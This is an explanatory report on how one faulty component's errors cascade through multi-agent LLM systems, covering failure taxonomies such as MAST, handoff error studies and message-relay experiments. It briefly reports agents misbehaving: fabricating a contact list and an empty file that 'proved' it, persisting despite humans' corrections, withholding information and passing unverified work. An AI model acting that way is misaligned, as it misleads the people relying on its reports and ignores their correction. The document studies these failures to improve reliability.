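# How one faulty component spreads errors through multi-agent systems and tool pipelines

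## What is an error cascade in a system of AI agents?

An error cascade is the spread of one component's error to other components that rely on its output. In a system of AI agents, this usually happens when one agent passes on a wrong output and the next accepts it as valid input. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) call this a cascading reliability failure in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework written for the Australian government. They add that the errors often spread silently, with broader consequences at each step.

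### Agents, handoffs and shared state

An agent is a language model that works in a loop of planning a step, acting through a tool and observing the outcome. A tool is any software the model can call, such as a web search, a database or a shell that runs commands. Ordinary code turns the model's text into actions and the outcomes back into text. The model therefore receives whatever a tool or another agent returns, true or false, as more text to work from.

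A multi-agent system contains two or more agents that can affect what the others do or know. Often one is an orchestrator, which assigns subtasks and combines the results, and the rest are subagents, which each do one subtask and report back. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a typical arrangement, in which a lead agent draws up a plan and creates subagents that search in parallel. The lead agent reads their condensed findings and decides whether to create more subagents. A separate agent then adds the citations. On Anthropic's internal research test, this system outperformed a single agent by 90.2%, though multi-agent systems used about fifteen times as many tokens (the word fragments that models process) as an ordinary chat.

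A handoff is the transfer of a message, result or file from one component to the next. Some software kits define the word more narrowly. OpenAI's developer guide *Orchestration and handoffs* uses it when a specialist agent takes control of the conversation, but not when a manager agent keeps control and calls specialists as tools. An error can pass between components in either arrangement, so "handoff" here covers both.

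Agents can also influence each other without sending each other anything, through shared state, meaning memory, message boards or files that several of them read and write. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of one lead agent and 999 helpers that reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Each agent had its own isolated machine, but they all shared a repository of proof files and a database where they claimed tasks, left notes and logged finished work. Teams on that scale are unusual. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and found that few outside software development deliberately connected agents to one another, and that many staged systems had only one agent active at a time.

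A system's topology is the pattern of which agents can send information to which others. In a chain, agent A sends to B, B to C and C to D, so an error at A has to pass through B and C to reach D. In a star, a wrong result from one subagent reaches the others only if the central orchestrator passes it along, but a wrong instruction from the orchestrator can reach all of them at once. In a mesh, every agent can send to every other, so five agents need ten links, compared with four in a chain or a star.

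Working systems don't fit these shapes exactly. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, tested six workflows, including debate, parallel voting and a feedback loop with a fixed number of rounds. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) models a chain in which each agent receives the original prompt and all earlier outputs, so D reads both A's original mistake and C's version of it. Shared state adds links that a diagram may leave out. Martin's team was nominally a star, but any helper could pass notes to any other through the database.

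### A research agent, an analyst agent and a writer agent

In an invented example, a user knows that a manufacturer sold 60,000 heat pumps in 2024 and asks how sales changed in 2025. A research agent looks up the 2025 figure and reports 40,000, noting that it covers only January to June. An analyst agent computes the change. A writer agent turns the analysis into a paragraph and publishes it.

Suppose the caveat is lost before it reaches the analyst. The analyst computes (40,000 − 60,000) / 60,000 and gets a fall of 33%. If sales held the same pace all year, the real total was 80,000, a rise of 33%. The user then reads that sales fell when they actually rose, even though the analyst's arithmetic was right and the writer's paragraph matched the analysis. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that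 combining safe agents does not guarantee a safe system.

The wrong figure can reach the analyst by three routes. The most direct is a message in which the research agent, or an orchestrator that relays its findings, shortens "40,000 from January to June" to "40,000 in 2025".

The same error lasts longer in a shared file. The research agent enters 40,000 in a spreadsheet column headed "2025 sales", which has no room for a note. The analyst reads it there, and so does any agent that opens the file next month. Correcting the original message would not change what they read. Reid and colleagues describe a similar case from 2025 in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a group chat and files. OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people, and another agent, asked to look it up, created an empty file with a matching name. Every agent that came across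 the file took it as proof that the list was real. Four agents spent four days searching for the list, while humans repeatedly told them that it did not exist.

The third route is a missing result. The orchestrator might send out two research agents, one for each half of the year, and never hear back from the second. If the analyst adds up whatever has arrived, the total is again 40,000. The error arises when the analyst treats the missing number as zero, although no agent has stated anything false before then.

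### How one component's failure becomes the next one's fault

Engineers who work on dependable computing distinguish between faults, errors and failures, commonly using the definitions in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the judged or supposed cause of an error. Faults can lie dormant until some input activates them. Many errors never cause a failure, because something overwrites the wrong value before it is used or a redundant part of the system compensates for it.

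Suppose the research agent in the heat-pump case is instructed to return only a single number. That instruction is a fault, which stays dormant as long as the numbers need no caveat. The half-year figure does need one, so it activates the fault, and the agent drafts an answer without the caveat. That draft is an error. When the agent sends it, the agent has failed, but the system as a whole has not, because the user has received nothing yet and there is still time to catch the mistake.

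A cascade is possible because, as Avižienis and colleagues explain, component A's failure appears to component B as an external fault, and the sequence starts again inside B. The analyst receives a bare 40,000 (fault), holds a false premise about the year (error) and delivers a wrong percentage (failure), which is an external fault for the writer. In *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*, Laprie names these steps activation (from fault to error), propagation (from error to failure) and causation (from one component's failure to the next one's fault).

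According to Avižienis and colleagues, an external fault harms a component only if that component already has a vulnerability, meaning an internal fault that allows the harm. An analyst agent has such a vulnerability if it compares two years without checking which months a figure covers. They also define trust by how little a component does to tolerate another's failures: the less it does, the more it trusts the other component. The trust need not be deliberate. By this definition, an agent that accepts every incoming message without checking it trusts its whole team completely.

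In the rest of this report, as in the study of AI agents, a "silent failure" is a run that ends wrong although no component signalled a problem when the fault occurred. Avižienis and colleagues call this "unsignaled" and use "silent failure" for a component that delivers nothing at all.

### Slips that add up and errors that spread

When people warn that errors "compound" over a long task, they can mean either of two things. One is that the steps' probabilities of success multiply. If each of n steps succeeds independently with probability p, all n succeed with probability pⁿ. For twenty steps at 95% each, that is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. For all twenty to succeed in nine runs out of ten, each step would have to succeed about 99.5% of the time.

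In this calculation, no error spreads from one agent to another. The calculation would also apply to twenty agents that each look up the population of a different country. On average, one of the twenty entries would be wrong, and that error would not affect the other nineteen.

In a cascade, an error in one step makes the outputs of later steps wrong, even if the agents carry out those later steps correctly. If the twenty steps form a chain, so that each computes from the one before, and only the third slips, steps 4 to 20 inherit the error. That one slip produces eighteen wrong outputs, and its cascade radius, the number of downstream stages that it corrupts, is seventeen. The chance of a run with no slip is still 36%, but each slip does more damage and calls for a different remedy. Checking the figure that the analyst agent received might have changed the paragraph about heat pumps. Raising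 the analyst's accuracy from 95% to 100% would not have, because the analyst made no mistake of its own.

Real chains are less mechanical than this, because a later agent may reject or revise what it receives. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) counts a false claim as adopted only if it becomes a commitment or a working premise in the next agent's output. Repetition alone does not count, and a writer agent that mentions the 40,000 to question it has not adopted it. *Hallucination Cascade* scores each output in a chain for invented content and condenses the scores into a ratio. A ratio below one means the chain damped the error, a ratio near one means it preserved the error, and a ratio above one means it amplified the error. Several groups have tried to build predictive models on measures of this kind.

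The final answer alone doesn't show whether an agent inherited an error or introduced it, because, as Yu and colleagues point out, agents can adopt and correct errors in quite different ways and still produce the same right or wrong result. They therefore run the same task twice under matched conditions, once with an injected error and once without, and compare each agent's inputs and outputs across the two runs. They also distinguish localized exposure, in which they plant the error at a single agent, from common exposure, in which every agent that reads the shared input gets the same error. Under common exposure, several agents can be wrong together even though no error has passed between them. This common-cause failure can look just like a cascade in the final output.

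### Why nothing crashes

Errors cascade in conventional software too, but many faults stop the program, which provides crude protection. A function that expects a number and receives a paragraph will usually raise an exception, so whoever runs it learns that something broke. Some engineers design systems to stop on purpose when they fail. Avižienis and colleagues call a system fail-stop if its failures are, to an acceptable extent, only halts.

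An error in free text rarely forces the system to halt. If "The company sold 40,000 heat pumps in 2025" loses its caveat, the sentence is still grammatical and a language model can still continue from it. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) notes that agents often exchange open-ended language that each one interprets on its own. In its fault-injection experiments, about a fifth of the failures were silent.

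The contrast with ordinary programs is one of degree, because they also accept a wrong number if it has the right type. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) tests agents on this kind of error. A timeout or a missing tool gives the agent an error message. With "silent corruption", the call succeeds and returns a value of the usual type and shape but with the wrong content, such as a number shifted by 20 to 60 percent or a list missing one element.

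Free text removes even the checks on form. Reid and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a travel assistant in which a chatbot forwards a contractor's request for a trip to Sydney in a plain sentence. The sentence is accurate but omits the departure airport and class of travel. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and buys a business-class fare from the wrong city. If the request had been a form with named fields, the airport and class fields would have been blank, and the booking agent could have stopped to ask.

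The flexibility that makes agents useful also contributes to error cascades. Anthropic found that telling an agent that a tool is failing, and letting it adapt, works surprisingly well. But this adaptability can also lead an agent to work around a gap that should have stopped it. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat one another as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, but struggle when they must interact as long-lived peers without a clear hierarchy.

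The Fermat project had both kinds of channel. The agents wrote their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so an invalid step fails the check instead of passing unnoticed to the next agent. Lean cannot check notes about which parts of the work are finished or which agent is doing what. Martin reports that the agents failed in an earlier attempt at the same theorem because they lost track of the state of the project.

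## What kinds of failure do studies of multi-agent systems find?

Most studies that classify failures in multi-agent systems start from traces, the logs of every message, tool call and result in a run. Later researchers often compare their work with MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* MAST has fourteen failure modes in three categories: flaws in the system's design, breakdowns between agents, and poor checking of results. Other researchers have classified individual messages, bug reports or security risks instead, and their results look quite different.

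### How Cemri and colleagues built MAST

Cemri and colleagues began with more than 150 traces from five open-source systems, each run on the kinds of task it was built for. ChatDev and MetaGPT imitate software companies, with agents in roles such as designer and tester. HyperAgent has a planner that directs agents to navigate, edit and run code. In AppWorld, a supervisor agent works with one agent for each app, such as Gmail or Spotify. AG2 is a general kit for building agent conversations, which they used to solve mathematics problems.

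The annotators started without a list of failure types. They labelled whatever they saw going wrong, compared each new label with the existing ones, and continued until they found no new kinds of failure in further traces. Each annotator spent more than twenty hours on this, partly because the traces averaged over 15,000 lines.

Three annotators then tested whether different people would apply the definitions the same way. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when annotators agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. On the first five traces, kappa was only 0.24. The annotators split, merged and redefined modes until they agreed about those five. Kappa was then 0.92 on five new traces and 0.84 on five more. The headline figure of 0.88 equals the average of these last two rounds, so it is based on ten traces.

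To label more traces than people could read, the researchers gave the definitions and some examples to o1, an OpenAI reasoning model. Its agreement with the human labels from the last round was decent, with a kappa of 0.77, but was measured on only five traces. In those traces, o1 found 77% of the failures that the annotators had marked, and the annotators had also marked about 83% of the failures it reported. By the October 2025 version, the collection had grown to 1,642 traces, more than ten times as many as the annotators had used to build the taxonomy, so the latest shares depend heavily on automatic labels.

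### The fourteen failure modes

The percentages in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* differ between versions. The paper initially covered about 150 traces, then a little over 200 in April 2025, and more than 1,600 in the version at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) still quotes the April percentages. The category now called "system design issues" was called "specification issues" in the April version.

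| Category | Failure modes | First version | April 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System design issues | Disobeying the task specification; disobeying the role specification; repeating steps; losing conversation history; not knowing when to stop | 37.2% | 41.8% | 44.2% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Resetting the conversation; failing to ask for clarification; drifting off the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own reasoning | 31.4% | 36.9% | 32.3% |
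| Task verification | Stopping too early; no or incomplete verification; incorrect verification | 31.4% | 21.3% | 23.5% |

These are shares of all the failures that the annotators or o1 labelled. One run can contain several failures, so the shares do not measure the proportion of runs that failed. The set of traces changed between the first two versions, so the drop in the verification share does not mean that agents got better at checking.

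In one example of a system design issue, ChatDev was asked for a standard Wordle game with a new five-letter word each day, but it wrote a program that chose from a small fixed list. When the researchers reworded the request to rule out a fixed list, ChatDev still used one and introduced new errors. The researchers attribute this to ChatDev's design, although they acknowledge that a model's limited ability to follow instructions can cause the same kind of failure.

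A login attempt in AppWorld illustrates misalignment between agents. The supervisor told the phone agent to log in with an email address. The phone agent had read in the documentation that the username was a phone number, but it tried the email address anyway and got an "invalid credentials" message. It then asked the supervisor for the correct username without mentioning that it should be a phone number, and the supervisor didn't ask about the format. The agents kept failing to log in and did not complete the task.

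In the verification example, a chess program passed all of ChatDev's reviews but still accepted illegal moves. The reviewing agent had checked things like whether the code compiled, but had not tested the program against the rules of chess.

In the April count, the most common individual failure modes were repeating steps (17.1%), acting against one's own reasoning (14.0%) and failing to ask for clarification (11.7%). Withholding information made up 1.7%, and ignoring another agent's input 0.2%. Taken at face value, these last two figures would suggest that agents seldom lose information when they hand work to each other.

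### Errors in individual messages

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked at handoffs more closely while developing AgentAsk, a module that asks an agent a short question when a message seems faulty. They audited 824 execution logs and had annotators classify each message from one agent to another. Agreement was high, with a Fleiss' kappa (a similar measure for several annotators) of 0.84. They found four kinds of error:

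- **Signal corruption (36.8%):** an agent passes on a wrong fact, a badly formed structure or a mistaken unit, and the next agent uses it as if it were right.
- **Data gap (29.1%):** a message omits something the next agent needs, such as a unit, a condition or an exceptional case.
- **Referential drift (27.3%):** two agents use the same name or pronoun for different things, or different names for the same thing.
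- **Capability gap (6.8%):** work goes to an agent that is not suited to it, as when an agent tuned for explanation has to do algebra.

The shares add up to 100%, so they show only how handoff errors divide among the four kinds, not what proportion of failed runs began with a bad handoff. Lin and colleagues do say that handoff errors account for most failures.

The 29.1% for data gaps and MAST's 1.7% for withheld information are compatible because they have different denominators and describe different things. If the sender never had the missing detail, the message has a data gap but the sender withheld nothing. If the receiver then guesses the detail, someone using MAST might label the run as a failure to ask for clarification. The low MAST figure is therefore only weak evidence that handoffs are safe.

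### Failures that developers report

Many failures begin outside the agents. For *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) collected 397 failure records from research papers and 1,196 from GitHub, where developers host code and discuss bugs. Their collection covers single-agent systems too, and includes failures in tools, servers and APIs (the interfaces through which programs call one another).

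The taxonomy has 65 types of failure. Each record also includes the stage of the work, a capability such as reasoning or acting, and a judgement about where responsibility lies. For example, a failed tool call is "agentic" if the agent invented an argument and "non-agentic" if the request was valid but the API was down. It may be "mixed" if the tool returned a malformed response and the agent failed to validate it. These cases look alike to the user, but engineers would have to fix different parts of the system.

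Li and colleagues found that 63% of the GitHub episodes belonged to types with no counterpart in MAST. This figure depends on how they matched the two lists. When they inspected 50 random episodes individually, they judged that MAST could not express 39 of them, compared with 33 under the type-by-type match. The two methods agreed on 36 of the 50. Every MAST mode had at least one counterpart among the 65 types, and MAST made finer distinctions about coordination between agents. Because MAST was built to explain how agents work together, it naturally covers failures such as a broken API in less detail.

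Failures of an external API or tool were the most common type on GitHub, making up 26.3% of the records there but only 2.8% of those from research papers. Planning failures made up 0.7% of the GitHub records and 8.1% of those from papers. Li and colleagues warn against treating these numbers as how often each failure really occurs. Developers can easily see and report a failed API call, but they may never report a poor plan that leads to a plausible answer, so silent failures are probably underrepresented on GitHub.

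*MASLab* (2025) describes another mundane failure that MAST has no separate mode for. AgentVerse, a multi-agent framework, starts by asking a model to list, in a fixed format, the agents to recruit. With Qwen-2.5-14B, a small open model, formatting errors caused 53% of the failures on one general-knowledge benchmark and 57% on a mathematics benchmark. In those runs the system produced no final answer, which is easy to notice, unlike the wrong sales figure in the heat-pump example.

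### Cascading failure as a security risk

None of these schemes has a category for the cascade itself, but OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software security risks, includes Cascading Failures as number eight (ASI08) in its top ten for agentic applications. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) summarize it in the launch post, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, as false signals that "cascaded through automated pipelines with escalating impact". According to the trade publication SC Media, OWASP describes the category as the amplification of an initial defect into system-wide impact. Its warning signs include rapid spread and spread between tenants, the separate customers who share a service. The original fault may be an attack or an honest mistake.

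OWASP (2025) drew on more than 100 experts for the list, so the list reflects informed judgement about which risks matter. It does not estimate how often cascades happen. The launch post names real incidents for six of the other categories, including a coding agent's "meltdown" at the software company Replit, but none for cascading failures.

### One lost caveat under four schemes

In the heat-pump example, the research agent dropped the half-year caveat because it was told to return a single number, and the analyst and writer agents based their work on the number without the caveat.

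An annotator using MAST could give this run several labels, because the research agent withheld information, the analyst failed to ask for clarification, and no agent properly verified the result. The instruction to return one number is clearly a design flaw, but it is harder to label. MAST's five design modes all describe something an agent does wrong during the run, such as disobeying the specification, and the research agent did exactly what it was told.

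Under AgentAsk's scheme, the message to the analyst has a data gap, and the analyst's message to the writer has signal corruption because it presents a wrong percentage as fact. With these labels, a reader can trace the error from one handoff to the next. In a table of totals, they would appear as two unrelated errors, although both came from one lost caveat.

Li and colleagues would trace the failure to the stage that introduced the defect, if the evidence identified it. If the orchestrator wrote the bad instruction while dividing up the task, they would label it an agentic failure at the planning stage. That label is the most useful one for someone repairing the system, but it would not show that the mistake went on to affect two more agents, because Li and colleagues split each bug report into episodes with a single fault.

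OWASP's category describes that spread without specifying its cause. It also fits this case only loosely, because one wrong paragraph is not really system-wide harm. It would fit more clearly if other agents used the published paragraph to set prices or order stock. None of the four schemes records the cascade radius, which is two here, counting the analyst and the writer.

Failures in real runs can also be hard to classify. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies MAST to three failures by teams of forecasting agents. In one, the later agents in a chain gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier agents had found any real evidence, which fits MAST's verification category. In another, agents dropped a correct minority view under pressure to agree, which fits the misalignment category. In the third, agents seeking consensus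 moved towards a midpoint, and no single MAST mode fitted well.

### How much the counts can tell us

A failure label often describes a symptom that could have several causes. Cemri and colleagues point out that an agent may lack information because another agent withheld it, the first agent ignored a message, its context was too long, or the system lost part of the conversation. They found correlations of up to 0.63 between individual failure modes and suspect that automatic annotators may confuse modes with similar symptoms. They also try to assign each failure to its origin, even if a verifier later missed it. This is sensible, but it requires the annotator to trace causes through a very long log.

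Changing the system gives better evidence about causes. When Cemri and colleagues improved the role descriptions in ChatDev, its success rate rose by 9.4 percentage points with the same model and user requests. Adding a check of the program against the overall goal raised it by 15.6 points. Some failures must therefore have come from the system's design, though ChatDev remained unreliable after both changes. Experiments that inject a known fault into a run give even better evidence, because the researchers already know where the error started.

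A study's findings also depend on which runs it includes. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) builds its taxonomy only from incorrect runs with several rounds of discussion. This suits a study of how communication goes wrong, but without successful runs for comparison, we can't tell which problems make failure more likely. If agents repeated steps in 60% of failed runs and 60% of successful ones, repetition would be common in failures but wouldn't help explain them.

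MAST's percentages are hard to apply today mainly because the systems it studied are old. The April version reports failure rates of 41% to 87% on different benchmarks for six systems running on GPT-4o and Claude 3 models. Those models are now several generations old, and ChatDev and MetaGPT date from 2023. The systems also failed in different ways. AppWorld often stopped too early, while OpenManus tended to repeat steps, so the overall share of each failure type depends on how many traces come from each system. Some of the most common failures may also come from old designs. Cemri and colleagues attribute repeated steps to rigid turn-taking rules, which a newer system need not have.

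The kinds of failure seem to have changed less over time than the percentages. Li and colleagues finalized their list of types and then tested it on 69 failure records from papers published between July 2025 and September 2026. All but one fitted an existing type, and the exception was "context collapse".

Rare failure modes may also become more important as teams grow. Losing conversation history made up only 3.3% of failures in MAST's April count, but Martin blames a similar problem for the earlier failed attempt at Fermat's Last Theorem. A large team working on a long proof has much more to keep track of than a few agents writing a chess program.

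## What gets lost when a message passes through several language models?

The half-year caveat in the heat-pump example disappeared in a single handoff. To measure how often such details disappear, researchers play a version of the telephone game with language models. The first model receives a text and writes a message, the second receives only that message and writes its own, and so on. The researchers can then check every message against the original text.

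### A news article relayed 100 times

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, wrote a 195-word news article about a city's plan to spend $4.7 million renovating three libraries. The article mentions a 6–3 council vote, a survey of residents, and a councilman who voted against the plan and thinks the budget is "likely to increase". They listed 26 items to track, including names, sums, quotes and hedges. They then sent the article through a chain of 100 relays and repeated the process 100 times. Each relay was a separate call to Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash, with no memory of earlier steps and the same instruction: "Share the important parts of this information with the next AI agent."

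On average, 8.8 of the 26 items (34%) reached the end. About two-thirds disappeared within the first 20 steps, and then the number levelled off. The article shrank to about 50 words but stayed on topic, because the model mostly deleted details and rarely replaced them.

Some kinds of item lasted much longer than others. The table gives the half-life of each kind, the number of steps after which half of its items were lost.

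| Survival after 100 relays | Kinds of item | Examples | Half-life in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half or more | Places, organizations, sums of money, quantities | Riverside, City Council, $4.7 million | Over 100 |
| 25% to 50% | Votes, dates, people | 6–3, September 2026, Susan Park | 7 to 57 |
| Under 25% | Percentages, durations, quotes, claims, hedges | 40%, two years, "likely to increase" | 1 to 3 |

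Hedges and claims had the shortest half-lives, at one step each. Ghafouri and Ferrara report that the facts the hedges qualified often persisted, so a tentative statement could reach the end of the chain as a firm one. This evidence is limited, though. The article contained only two hedges, and the three tracked claims, such as the councilman's view that the timeline was unrealistic, vanished just as quickly. In many chains, the councilman's whole objection probably disappeared, not just the word "likely".

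### Why a lost caveat does not come back

Each agent selects what to pass on using only the message it receives. Once "from January to June" has been dropped from the heat-pump figure, nothing in the message shows the next agent that the dates are missing.

How much of a point survives a relay also depends on what else is in the message. In another of their experiments, Ghafouri and Ferrara relayed arguments about whether to allow apartment buildings in areas of single-family homes. The environmental argument kept 34% of its key phrases when it was relayed alone, but only 14% when it shared a text with three other arguments. Caveats can be lost in the same way, because they usually appear alongside a headline figure that seems more important.

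This selection would also explain why the texts lost very little after step 20. By then they were short, and the remaining items were the ones the model tended to judge important every time. If every item had run the same risk of being lost at every step, a text that kept 34% of its items after 20 steps would have kept only 0.34⁵, or about 0.5%, after 100.

A later agent can't restore a missing item unless it guesses or has another source. At the end of each chain, Ghafouri and Ferrara asked the model to present the text to a human reader, and the average number of items rose only from 8.7 to 8.8.

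Agents seldom recover facts missing from a message, even when they can investigate for themselves. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, built 56 small text games with hidden rules. Eight agents took turns playing one life each, and each left the next a note of at most 300 characters. With the two strongest models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, a fact that was right in one note was still right in the next almost 90% of the time. A fact missing from one note appeared in the next only about 15% of the time, even though the agent writing the next note had played a life in between.

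### Cautious and confident texts end up sounding alike

Ghafouri and Ferrara tested certainty more directly with ten short texts about artificial sweeteners and weight. In the most cautious text, the link was "speculative", while in the most assertive, weight loss was "a biological certainty". They sent each text through 100 chains of 100 relays and had the results scored from 0 to 10 for assertiveness.

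The original texts ranged from 2.4 to 7.2 in how assertive they sounded, but after 100 relays they were all close to 4.4. Relaying made the cautious texts more assertive and the assertive ones more cautious. As a result, an agent near the end of a pipeline can no longer tell from the wording whether the first agent was guessing or had strong evidence.

Ghafouri and Ferrara then recruited about 200 people for each type of text and showed them either originals or relayed versions. On a seven-point scale, readers rated the relayed version as more credible than the original for both a cautious text about sweeteners (4.42 against 3.78) and an assertive one (4.31 against 3.42). They also thought the relayed versions had a more appropriate level of confidence, even though the relays had no new evidence about sweeteners.

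These ratings may partly reflect how odd the originals were, since the researchers had deliberately made them sound timid or overconfident. Readers of the library article, by contrast, rated the relayed version as less sufficient than the original, though noticing this would not have told them what was missing. Those who read the relayed version answered only 42% of factual questions correctly (compared with 81% for readers of the original), and only 1% of them could identify the councilman who had voted against the plan.

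### Chains that translate or revise

Passing a text through a series of model calls can change its meaning even when each step is supposed to preserve everything. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having models translate English documents into another language and back 100 times. It used 450 extracts from books, film scripts and news, and two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Another model then checked how many of the original facts each English version still supported.

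News articles lost accuracy roughly five times as fast when translated through Thai as through French. One article originally described a lorry driver who was fined after slabs fell off his vehicle and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. By the tenth round, a bus had been fined $50,000, and by the hundredth, a small car had received $50,000 in compensation. A check only for the number 50,000 would have missed these errors, because the number was still there but no longer referred to the car's value.

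The agents in *Hallucination Cascade* revise earlier answers instead of relaying them. The researchers ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten topics, such as DNA and the Roman Empire. In the three-agent chains, the average score for invented content fell from 0.42 to 0.27, but factual accuracy also fell, from 78.9% to 76.9%. The researchers also tracked individual claims from one agent to the next. Agents corrected 35% of the claims, deleted 11%, and "overcorrected" another 4%, meaning that they distorted or removed a claim that had been true.

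Some of the improvement may come from the order of the models. The published averages imply that GPT-5.3 always answered first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama 3 70B third, and Llama had the lowest score for invented content. When the researchers varied the order, chains that ended with GPT-5.3 finished with a score of about 0.33. That is still better than the single agent's 0.42, so revision probably did help. Revision also let each agent compare the latest version with earlier ones, which agents in a pure relay cannot do.

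### How much depends on the instruction?

The model in the library experiment may have left things out because it was told to "share the important parts", which can be read as a request for a summary. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of 576 social simulations with language models, includes a test of how much such wording matters. The auditors reran an earlier telephone game with 15 agents, in which the original instructions were to pass information on "as accurately as possible". Without that phrase, the messages drifted from the original significantly faster.

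The auditors also told some agents to be as inaccurate as possible. The difference between these agents and those given no instruction about accuracy was not statistically significant, but the p-value of 0.079 is too close to the usual threshold of 0.05 to conclude that the two conditions are equivalent.

In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) told every agent to reissue the complete message. Each message was a work briefing with twelve facts, such as who owned a task, when it was due and what the team must not do. After six relays through DeepSeek-V4-Flash, at least 97% of the facts survived in every format Zeng tried. When the instruction also asked for every number, name and code to be kept verbatim, all the facts survived.

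Zeng used different models and texts from Ghafouri and Ferrara, so the instruction may not explain the whole gap between their results. But another of Ghafouri and Ferrara's findings also suggests that wording matters a lot. They relayed a social media post that expressed anxiety about a new job, and after 100 relays a model still classified 96% of the results as anxious. When they then asked for a version for a human reader, the figure dropped to 27%, and most of the other versions sounded hopeful.

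The objection therefore limits what the library experiment can show about language models in general. It is less reassuring for people who run pipelines, because many real handoffs do include a request for a summary or the key findings.

### From 100 relays to three or ten

Few pipelines pass a message through 100 agents, so the level at which the texts eventually settle has little practical importance. The first few steps matter much more, and the most fragile items disappeared during those steps. Hedges, quotes and percentages had half-lives of one to three steps, so a message could easily lose most of them in a three-stage pipeline with the same model and instruction.

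Zeng's results show that a capable model can avoid this loss over six stages. Qwen2.5-1.5B, which is small enough to run on a home computer, did much worse, keeping between 61% and 82% of the facts, depending on the format. Companies sometimes use small models for routine handoffs to save money, and one of them could lose facts that the stronger models in the chain would have kept.

Real agents also do more than copy messages. If the heat-pump analyst passes on only a percentage, the writer can't check which months the figures covered. Zeng cites an experiment by Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi in which accuracy fell from 90.7% to 22.5% over five stages, and suggests that such large drops happen when stages transform the content. When Zeng asked each agent to say which part of the briefing was most urgent before passing it on, the share of surviving facts changed by less than two percentage points,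 but this is a much lighter task than a real analysis.

In short chains, a capable model required to preserve everything can do so for at least six steps, but a model asked for the important parts can drop a caveat in a single step. The number of stages is therefore a poor guide to the risk unless we also know what each stage is required to do to the message.

### Addresses and tokens that must stay exact

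Some values stop working after even a small change. A signed web address, for example, gives temporary access to a file and contains a signature that the server calculates from the rest of the address. If an agent shortens the address or changes a character, the signature no longer matches and the server refuses the request. Many access tokens also expire, so even an exact copy fails if an agent uses it too late.

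Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *CONTRACTBENCH*, tested 38 models on 33 tasks that involve such values. A simulated clock controlled when the values expired, and a program checked whether each one had arrived unchanged. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded in 77 of 99 attempts. The test did not include the GPT-6 models that Liu used, so the best score today may well be higher. Newer models did not always do better, and successive versions of GPT-5 scored 23%, 71%, 49% and 75%.

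The failure rate includes more than copying mistakes, since agents could also fail by sending requests too quickly or by calling a service during planned downtime. The software around the model can also corrupt a value by cutting off a long address, re-encoding its special characters or reordering its parts. The test involves one agent that carries values from one tool call to the next, and a chain of agents would have more opportunities to damage them.

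These errors are easier to notice than a lost caveat, because the server usually rejects a damaged address. A fairly simple remedy is to have ordinary code carry the exact value while the agents refer to it by a short name. The code would still have to keep the value unchanged and replace it before it expired.

### Ways to lose less

The best-supported remedy is to pass the source along. Liu compared several versions of the eight-agent chain, scoring each life from 0 to 5. On the ten games where handoffs cost GPT-6.1 Sol the most, its average score in the second half of the chain was as follows:

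- **1.65** when each agent wrote its note from the previous note and its own life.
- **3.47** when the writer could also read the full record of earlier lives, although the next agent still received only 300 characters.
- **4.29** when the next agent received the full record itself.
- **4.24** when a single agent played every life and remembered all of them.

The 300-character limit therefore caused less of the loss than writing each summary from the previous one. Across all 56 games, access to the record raised the score by less, from 3.77 to 4.16. The games are also puzzles in which agents must work out the rules, so the numbers may not carry over to research or office work. Still, a system can easily store the original material outside the agents' working context and give it to whichever agent writes the next summary. In the heat-pump example, the analyst would then see the words "January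 to June" if it opened the sales table.

None of these experiments directly tested separate fields for uncertainty and provenance (where a fact came from). As with the form in the travel-booking example, a blank "period covered" field would show that something was missing, and code could refuse the message. The closest evidence comes from Zeng, who had the small Qwen model put each briefing into six fixed fields. The model lost about 20% of the facts at the first step, more than when it wrote prose and was told to keep everything exact. It lost only another five percentage points over the next five relays, less than in any other format. Over all six relays, prose with the instruction to be exact still kept slightly more facts.

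Fixed fields preserve errors as well as facts. When Zeng replaced a person's name with a wrong one halfway along the chain, the wrong name survived to the end in 97% of the chains with fixed fields, and in at least 83% with every other format. Liu also found little benefit from more elaborate notes. Agents did no better when they had to keep a ledger of what they had confirmed, ruled out and left open, or mark what they had verified. A field for caveats can help only if the agent received the caveat in the first place.

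The last remedy is to use fewer relays. This helps most when each relay summarizes, because most of the loss happens in the first few summaries. It does not necessarily require fewer agents. In Liu's experiment, replacing the agent after every life did no measurable harm as long as each new agent received the full record. Five agents that each read the original are therefore likely to lose less than three that each read only the previous agent's summary.

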